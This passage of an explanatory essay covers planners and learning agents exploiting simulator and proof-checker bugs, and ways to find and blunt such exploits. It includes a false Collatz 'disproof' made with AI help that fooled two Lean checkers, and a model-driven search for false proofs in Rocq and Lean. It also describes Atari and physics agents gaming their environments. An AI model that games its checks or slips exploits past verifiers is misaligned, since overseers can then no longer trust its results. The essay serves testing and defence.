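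Knight and Leveson limited the precision to prevent false alarms. In an earlier experiment elsewhere, programs had seemed to disagree because they calculated the same quantity in a different order, so Knight and Leveson gave the students a comparison function that ignored tiny differences. A tester who compares two physics engines faces the same trade-off, since a tighter tolerance raises more false alarms and a looser one can hide real disagreements.

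A simple model shows how separate work can still produce shared failures. Let p(x) be the chance that a newly written program gets input x wrong, and q(x) the same for a program from another team. If p and q are the averages over all inputs, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

average of p(x)·q(x) = p·q + Cov(p(x), q(x)).

The covariance is positive when both teams find the same inputs difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each team gets a hard input wrong half the time, and neither makes any other mistakes. Then p and q are both 0.005 and their product is 0.000025, but both programs fail on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 of the inputs, a hundred times the product.

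The programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application and did not claim that multiple versions were useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that these critics misdescribed the experiment.

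Different physics engines can fail on the same input. Both PhysX and ODE let balls fall through the walls in Boeing's pyramid test, so a plan that relied on this bug in one engine might have passed a replay in the other.

### A false disproof that passed two checkers

A proof checker tests each step of a proof against the rules, roughly as a replay does for a plan. In July 2026, a false proof passed two separately written checkers by exploiting a different bug in each.

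The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained none of the placeholders that Lean programmers use for missing steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

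Kumar reportedly published the disproof as a cheeky part of his company's launch. He was not trying to convince mathematicians that the conjecture was false. The company uses a rival proof checker called Candle. *Candle*, by Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, describes this checker, whose own code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The weakness in Lean was real, but Kumar had a commercial interest in showing it.

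In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' postmortem at length. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

The kernel's bug involved data types with phantom parameters, which are parameters that don't appear in any of the type's stored fields. When such a type appeared inside the definition of another, the kernel built a simplified version of it that left out the phantom parameter, so the kernel never checked what the parameter contained. An invalid expression there was enough to prove anything. In planning terms, T_code departed from T_spec. According to the postmortem, the bug was in the implementation and not in Lean's underlying theory.

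The disproof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in Rust. Nanoda did check the phantom parameter, but the version used had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structured value, nanoda did not verify the type name that the expression gave. The disproof put an expression with a wrong type name in the phantom parameter, which the kernel did not check.

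The bug in nanoda, Bailey's checker, had been reported by someone else and fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof passed the version without the fix, but an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report, so it is unclear whether the model discovered both bugs or read about one of them.

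According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), this bug affected comparator, Lean's tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, whereas the kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found did not. Comparator can run nanoda as well as the kernel, and Lean describes the guarantee in that case as depending on at least one of the two being correct. That condition was not met with the old version of nanoda, because both it and the kernel were incorrect.

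A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported this part from that kernel. Counting independent checkers therefore requires knowing where their code came from. Even checkers written separately may share a flaw. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, part of a public comparison of Lean checkers, describes a flaw in several kernels that could make two different expressions count as equal when their hashes, the short numbers that programs use to compare long expressions quickly, collided.

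The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs. Later release notes support this. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists another kernel bug that could get a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, describes fixes for three more, which AI-driven adversarial testing had found. Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, as saying of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening."

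### When the search aims at both checkers

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for cross-checking, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. However, the Collatz disproof used a different bug in each checker, so it did not need a shared one.

Suppose two checkers wrongly accept a bad plan with probabilities p and q. If they fail independently, both accept a randomly chosen bad plan with probability pq. If p and q are each one in 10,000, that is one in 100 million. This figure applies only to plans that nobody selected for passing the checks. A search that rewards passing both checks favors the rare bad plans that both accept, so it can return them far more often.

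The search may also find plans that fool both checkers much faster than random sampling would. If it can test plans against each checker separately, it needs about 1/p = 10,000 attempts to find a trick that works on the first and 1/q = 10,000 to find one that works on the second. If a single plan can contain both tricks, the search needs about 20,000 attempts instead of 100 million. This fails when the tricks conflict, for example if one requires a robot to stand still and the other requires it to run.

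A planner can end up searching for plans that two simulators both wrongly accept, even if no one intends it. Suppose a company uses a second simulator only to check finished plans, and each time it rejects one, an engineer asks the planner for another. If every plan exploits the first simulator and the second wrongly accepts one such plan in a thousand, the first plan has a 0.1% chance of being accepted. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is accepted rises to 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

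The company should record how many plans the second simulator has rejected, and trace each rejection to its cause before asking for another plan. Repairing the first simulator removes the exploit, while asking again without a repair only gives the planner another chance to pass the second simulator. It also helps to keep one check whose results never reach the planner or the people adjusting it.

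That last check will be more useful if it works differently from the others. The Lean program that translates source code for the kernel also checks types. It would have caught the invalid expression in the Collatz disproof, but the disproof bypassed it by passing the definition directly to the kernel. For a robot's plan, a similar check might involve calculating the fuel use by hand or slowly trying the first few moves on the real road.

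## Searching for exploits on purpose and making them unreliable

A company can search for simulator bugs before its planner returns a suspicious plan. It can run the planner's search with a score that rewards broken rules, then fix the bugs it finds. It can also change the simulator so that the planner gains less from the bugs the company missed.

### Rewarding the planner for breaking rules

A planner maximises whatever score it receives, so we can turn it into a tester just by changing the score. The new score can measure how badly a plan breaks an invariant. For example, under the delivery robot's rules, x + f can't exceed 4 before the first refill, so we can score each plan by the highest value of x + f − 4 that it reaches before refilling. Every legal plan scores 0, while "right, right, right" ends at (5, 255) and scores 256.

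A graded score usually works better than one that only records whether a plan broke a rule. In a physics engine, a plan that creates a tenth of a joule from nothing can lead the search to one that creates ten joules. A yes-or-no score gives the search no direction until it finds its first violation.

If nobody can list the right invariants, the score can be the largest disagreement between two simulators after a single step from the same state. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a related method for comparing two control systems. Each system runs in its own copy of the same simulated environment, and reinforcement learning searches for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. A tester looking for simulator bugs would instead send the same list of actions to two different simulators.

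A search for exploits can also use the planner's ordinary score, if someone has worked out a limit that no legal plan can exceed. Any delivery worth more than 11 points must use a bug. Because the objective stays the same, this search finds exploits that the planner would return in normal use. It misses exploits that only raise a bad plan to a mediocre score.

A search for failures can return ones too unlikely to matter. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) therefore rewards failures more if the events leading to them are likely. The tester can use Monte Carlo tree search, which makes it a planner in the strict sense. Someone testing a simulator could similarly favour states close to those in the planner's usual plans.

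### Lambert's adversarial verification

In Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the cartwheeling cheetahs, suggests making use of reinforcement learning's tendency to exploit environments. He describes a robot that moves objects from a pile onto a conveyor belt, and a second agent that chooses the objects and the belt's speed. The second agent's reward is the negative of the robot's, so it learns to set up situations in which the robot drops things. Lambert calls this adversarial verification and says a couple of companies have told him they already do it.

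Lambert uses the agent to test the robot's controller and assumes the simulator is accurate. The same agent could test the simulator if it were rewarded for breaking invariants. For example, in the PhysX fault that threw a can out of a basket, an agent that chose the can's weight and the basket's thickness could have been rewarded for the energy the can gained. With Lambert's original reward, engineers might have blamed the failure on a weak grip.

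He expects that deciding which objects the agent may choose from will be difficult. A wide choice produces shapes that no robot could pick up, which he considers uninteresting. This matters less when testing a simulator, because it should obey the laws of physics even for such objects.

### How many bugs game testers have found

Studies of game testing give some idea of how well such agents work. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts trained agents to reach goals in a small 3D level. One wall lacked a collision mesh, the data that makes it solid. A scripted agent that followed the level's navigation map missed this bug, but the trained agents learned to walk through the wall. In a second level, the researchers set up five spots where players would get stuck, and they could identify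 all five from where the agents ran out of time.

The agents were rewarded only for moving towards the goal. Bergdahl and colleagues argue that not knowing how people are meant to play helps the agents find exploits. It also means that someone else has to notice the exploit. Here, the researchers saw it on a map of where the agents had been.

Planners in the strict sense have had mixed results. In *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing* (2020), human testers of a small grid game together found 90% of its bugs, and individual testers found about half as many. Tree-search planners with goals learned from human testers found all the bugs in most variants, with 40 milliseconds of computing time. The baseline planners found at most 44%, and only 40% with more time. A planner that is good at its usual task may rarely try the moves that reveal bugs because they don't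 help with that task.

Agents with human-like goals don't always find more bugs than people do. In a second, larger game in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019), people found every bug. Tree search found 90% with human-like goals and 76% with artificial ones, even with five runs combined.

Commercial games are harder to test. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, which combines evolution with reinforcement learning to balance progress in a game against exploration. Wuji used four automatic checks based on 1,349 real bugs and found three new bugs that developers confirmed. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025), it reached only about 30% of the crash points in one game. TITAN, a system built on language models, detected 82% of nine planted bugs overall.

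More recent language models can also explain what is wrong. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, planted 48 bugs in the quests of an unpublished role-playing game. Language-model agents tried to complete the quests without seeing the game's code and reported anything that differed from what they expected. Another language model, which had the code and a list of the planted bugs, judged the reports. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the planted bugs, and they also found 11 and 10 unplanted ones, respectively. The judge found no false reports among Astra's 67, though one remained inconclusive.

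Eleven of the planted bugs were design problems, such as misleading directions, and many of the others made quests harder or impossible, so these figures don't measure how well the agents find exploits. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) comes closer, using trained agents to look for tricks that score goals unusually often in the hockey game NHL26. The project tries to make the agents behave differently from one another while still scoring well, because otherwise every run could find the same trick and miss the others.

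### Fuzzers that restore saved games

Saving and restoring states helps testers for the same reason it helps planners. A version of Go-Explore, the search that keeps an archive of saved states, looks for places where players fall through floors or get stuck in walls. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, used it to cover a 1.5 by 1.5 kilometre game world within ten hours on one machine. It covered far more ground than agents rewarded for curiosity.

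*Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) presents a fuzzer that saves the complete state of a virtual machine. It can save a game of Super Mario Bros. just before a difficult jump, then try many variations of the next inputs, restoring the saved state after each one. With frequent saving, it solved levels 11 times as fast on average as IJON, an earlier fuzzer. On 52 processor cores, it solved the first level in under 26 seconds, the time a perfect player needs to play it once.

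IJON never solved level 2-1, so its developers thought the level might be impossible. Nyx-Net, which searches faster, solved it repeatedly by exploiting a glitch that lets Mario jump off a wall. IJON had occasionally used wall jumps to escape from pits, but it never found the one needed to complete this level.

### Seven false proofs in Rocq and none in Lean

Proof checkers have a particularly clear invariant, which is that nobody should be able to prove False, a statement that is false by definition. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 look for such proofs, with tips from experts. It found seven in the proof assistant Rocq, three across two unofficial checkers for Lean, and none in Lean's official kernel. The tips for Rocq were more precise, so the results don't show that Lean's kernel was more reliable than Rocq.

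Lean's clean record ended in July, when its developers fixed the kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found and the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's release notes of 10 August list twelve kernel changes, and five of them, including those two, fix faults that could make Lean accept a false proof. If any of these faults existed in March, Claude's search missed them.

### What 10,000 clean runs show

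A planner can run many times, which makes a clean result easier to interpret. Suppose each run has a probability p of returning an exploit that the tester would recognise. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.0003, so a planner that runs 1,000 times a day could still return an exploit about every three days.

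The runs must be independent, with new random seeds and with start states drawn from the planner's real tasks. Running a deterministic planner 10,000 times from the same state counts as only one test. The bound covers only exploits that the checks can detect. If they detect half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/n. Planting bugs is one way to estimate that share, although planted bugs may be easier to spot than real ones.

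The old bound no longer applies if the search method changes or the budget grows. Suppose one candidate plan in 100 billion uses a profitable bug, and a planner draws a million candidates independently in each run. The planner then finds the bug in about one run in 100,000, and there is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 runs finds it. A planner that draws a billion candidates finds the bug in 1% of its runs, which is 33 times the bound of 0.0003, and one that draws 100 billion finds it in 63% of its runs.

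Stérin's search gives no such bound. Expert tips guided it towards promising parts of the code, so it was not a set of independent runs with a fixed chance of success. Such guidance can make a search much better at finding bugs, but there is then no simple way to calculate a probability from a failed search.

### Noise on features the designer doesn't trust

Testing will miss some bugs, but a planner gains less from a bug that doesn't work reliably. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers in simulation, proposed separating the simulator features that the designer has modelled carefully and wants the robot to use from all the others, including side effects of how the code works. The simulator varies these other features randomly between trials, widely enough that a controller that depends on them can't score well consistently.

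In a 1995 experiment by Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, evolved controllers behaved on a small two-wheeled robot much as they had in simulation when the simulated noise matched the real noise. The match was worse when the noise level was unrealistic. Adding as much noise as possible is therefore a mistake. Controllers that don't exploit the simulator may lose information they need, and others may come to depend on the noise itself.

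Noise also does little against a bug that helps the planner at every noise level. For example, suppose the time step for the physics engine's fast spring (ω = 10) is chosen at random between 0.002 and 0.01 seconds for each ten-second run. The energy grows by a factor of about 7 with the shortest step and 21,000 with the longest, with an average of about 2,700. A planner that ranks plans by their average score would therefore still choose to oscillate quickly. Ranking plans by their worst score would cut the apparent gain to a factor of about 7, but it would also make the planner very cautious about everything else.

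### Randomised physics parameters

A designer can also vary physical quantities that the robot does use, such as mass, friction and motor strength. An exploit that needs a block to slip at the right moment may work with one friction value and fail with another. Robot researchers use this method mainly to prepare trained policies for real machines. In 2018, for example, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues found that a policy trained with randomised physics pushed a puck on a real robot arm about as reliably as in simulation. Such results show that the method helps when the model is inaccurate, but they are only indirect evidence that it stops exploits.

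How much uncertain fuel use restricts the planner depends on the range of possible values. If the delivery robot might burn either one or two units of fuel per cell, no legal plan is sure to reach the customer, because at two units the robot runs out of fuel after one move. A narrower range would leave the task possible but might require the robot to carry spare fuel on every trip.

The robot's exploit would still work under either range, because the faulty code never checks the tank. Box surfing also relies on a missing check, so it would probably still work if the boxes' weight changed.

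### Sticky actions in Atari games

In the Atari games, researchers wanted to stop agents from succeeding with a memorised list of actions. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced sticky actions for this purpose. If the agent chooses action a, the emulator receives

A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, and the previous action with probability ς.

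With ς = 0.25, a new joystick movement takes effect on the intended frame 75% of the time. An exploit that needs ten movements on exact frames therefore works 0.75^10, or about 6%, of the time, and one that needs 20 works about 0.3% of the time.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute, which replays and extends successful lists of actions, with two learning methods that respond to the screen. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, while Sarsa uses simpler calculations on hand-designed image features. The table gives average scores with and without sticky actions.

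| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and no longer outscored both DQN and Sarsa in Space Invaders. DQN never lost more than 11%. Sarsa lost 19% in Space Invaders, more than the variation between its runs, so sticky actions can also lower the scores of agents that don't memorise.

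Other kinds of noise can do more harm. In Q\*bert, a single random jump can throw the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can protect itself by letting go of the joystick before it lands near an edge, because the unwanted jump is then unlikely to continue for long enough. Random starts leave the agent in full control, but the game is deterministic after the first moments. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can still exploit bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and give Q\*bert as an example.

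The network that made Q\*bert's pyramid blink played from random starts, and its trick usually failed. Its average score was still very high because each success earned about 970,000 points. If a failed attempt earns about 4,000 points, the trick beats the average of the best other training run whenever it works more than about 1.3% of the time. Sticky actions would push the success rate below 1.3% only if the trick needed about 16 or more movements on exact frames.

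An agent that watches the screen can also adapt. For example, when luring the snake Coily off the pyramid, it can wait for Coily to come close and jump a few frames late without losing much. Sticky actions therefore work best against exploits that need exact timing and have a modest payoff.

Planners can exploit noise in a way that trained policies can't. If the random seed is part of the saved state, a planner can search for actions that suit that particular seed. If it isn't, the planner can restore the state and repeat a risky move until the noise is favourable. A trick that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. The tester should therefore rescore the returned plan with noise the planner has never seen.

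### Ending a run when an invariant breaks

The simulator can check its invariants after every step and stop the run at the first violation, but the scoring of stopped runs needs some thought. When MuJoCo stopped the cartwheeling cheetahs' runs, the agents kept the points they had already earned. The delivery robot, by contrast, loses a point for each action, so if it couldn't reach the customer legally, it would lose fewer points by breaking a rule to end the run early.

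Scoring every violating plan below every legal plan solves both problems. In the delivery task, a legal plan of up to nine actions scores at least −9, so a score of −10 for violating plans is low enough. The hide-and-seek game similarly penalised agents for leaving the arena. Most evidence for the method comes from cases like this, where a designer blocked one known trick.

If a check is too strict, ordinary rounding or a hard collision can end a legal run. If it is too loose, small violations can add up. Suppose an engine stops any run in which energy grows by more than 0.5% in a step. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the planner can choose a spring with ω just below 7.07 and stay within the limit, but after 1,000 steps the energy is almost 147 times its starting value. A second limit on the total energy gained would catch this. Neither limit would catch an exploit that breaks none of the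 listed rules.

### When to patch and when to add noise

A correct patch removes an exploit completely without making other plans worse. Patching is better than adding noise when someone has traced the cause and the exploit works reliably, as with the robot's empty tank. Noise would leave that exploit in place and make every other plan worse.

General measures such as noise are more useful when the bugs are unknown or too numerous to fix one at a time. Collision code may mishandle hundreds of rare arrangements like the touching corners that threw Karl Sims's creatures into the air, and slightly varying objects' positions may prevent most of them. General measures are also the only option if a company can't change the engine's code. A patch can't entirely remove errors from time steps, but a better integrator can reduce them far more efficiently than noise can.

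The changes to Lean's kernel in August combine both approaches. Besides the five repairs, the Lean project lists four changes that harden the kernel, for instance by checking more invariants explicitly. One of the repairs makes the kernel reject all user names containing "_nested". The kernel used such names internally, and a clash with a user's name could let a false proof through. The ban also affects honest users, but they can easily choose other names.

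After patching an exploit, testers should keep it as a permanent test. Maniar and Banatt had a language model turn successful playthroughs into scripts that run without the model, and one script completed their whole game in 7.6 minutes. Some early scripts failed because they relied on the recorded positions of characters that move. A small change to the simulator can likewise stop a planner's recorded exploit from working without fixing the bug, so testers should store the rule the exploit broke as well as its actions.

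Testers should search for new exploits with the noise switched off. An exploit that works every time without noise but only 1% of the time with it is a hundred times harder to find in the noisy simulator, where the planner may still benefit from using it. Testers should patch the exploits they find, search again, and switch the noise on only for the planner's ordinary work.
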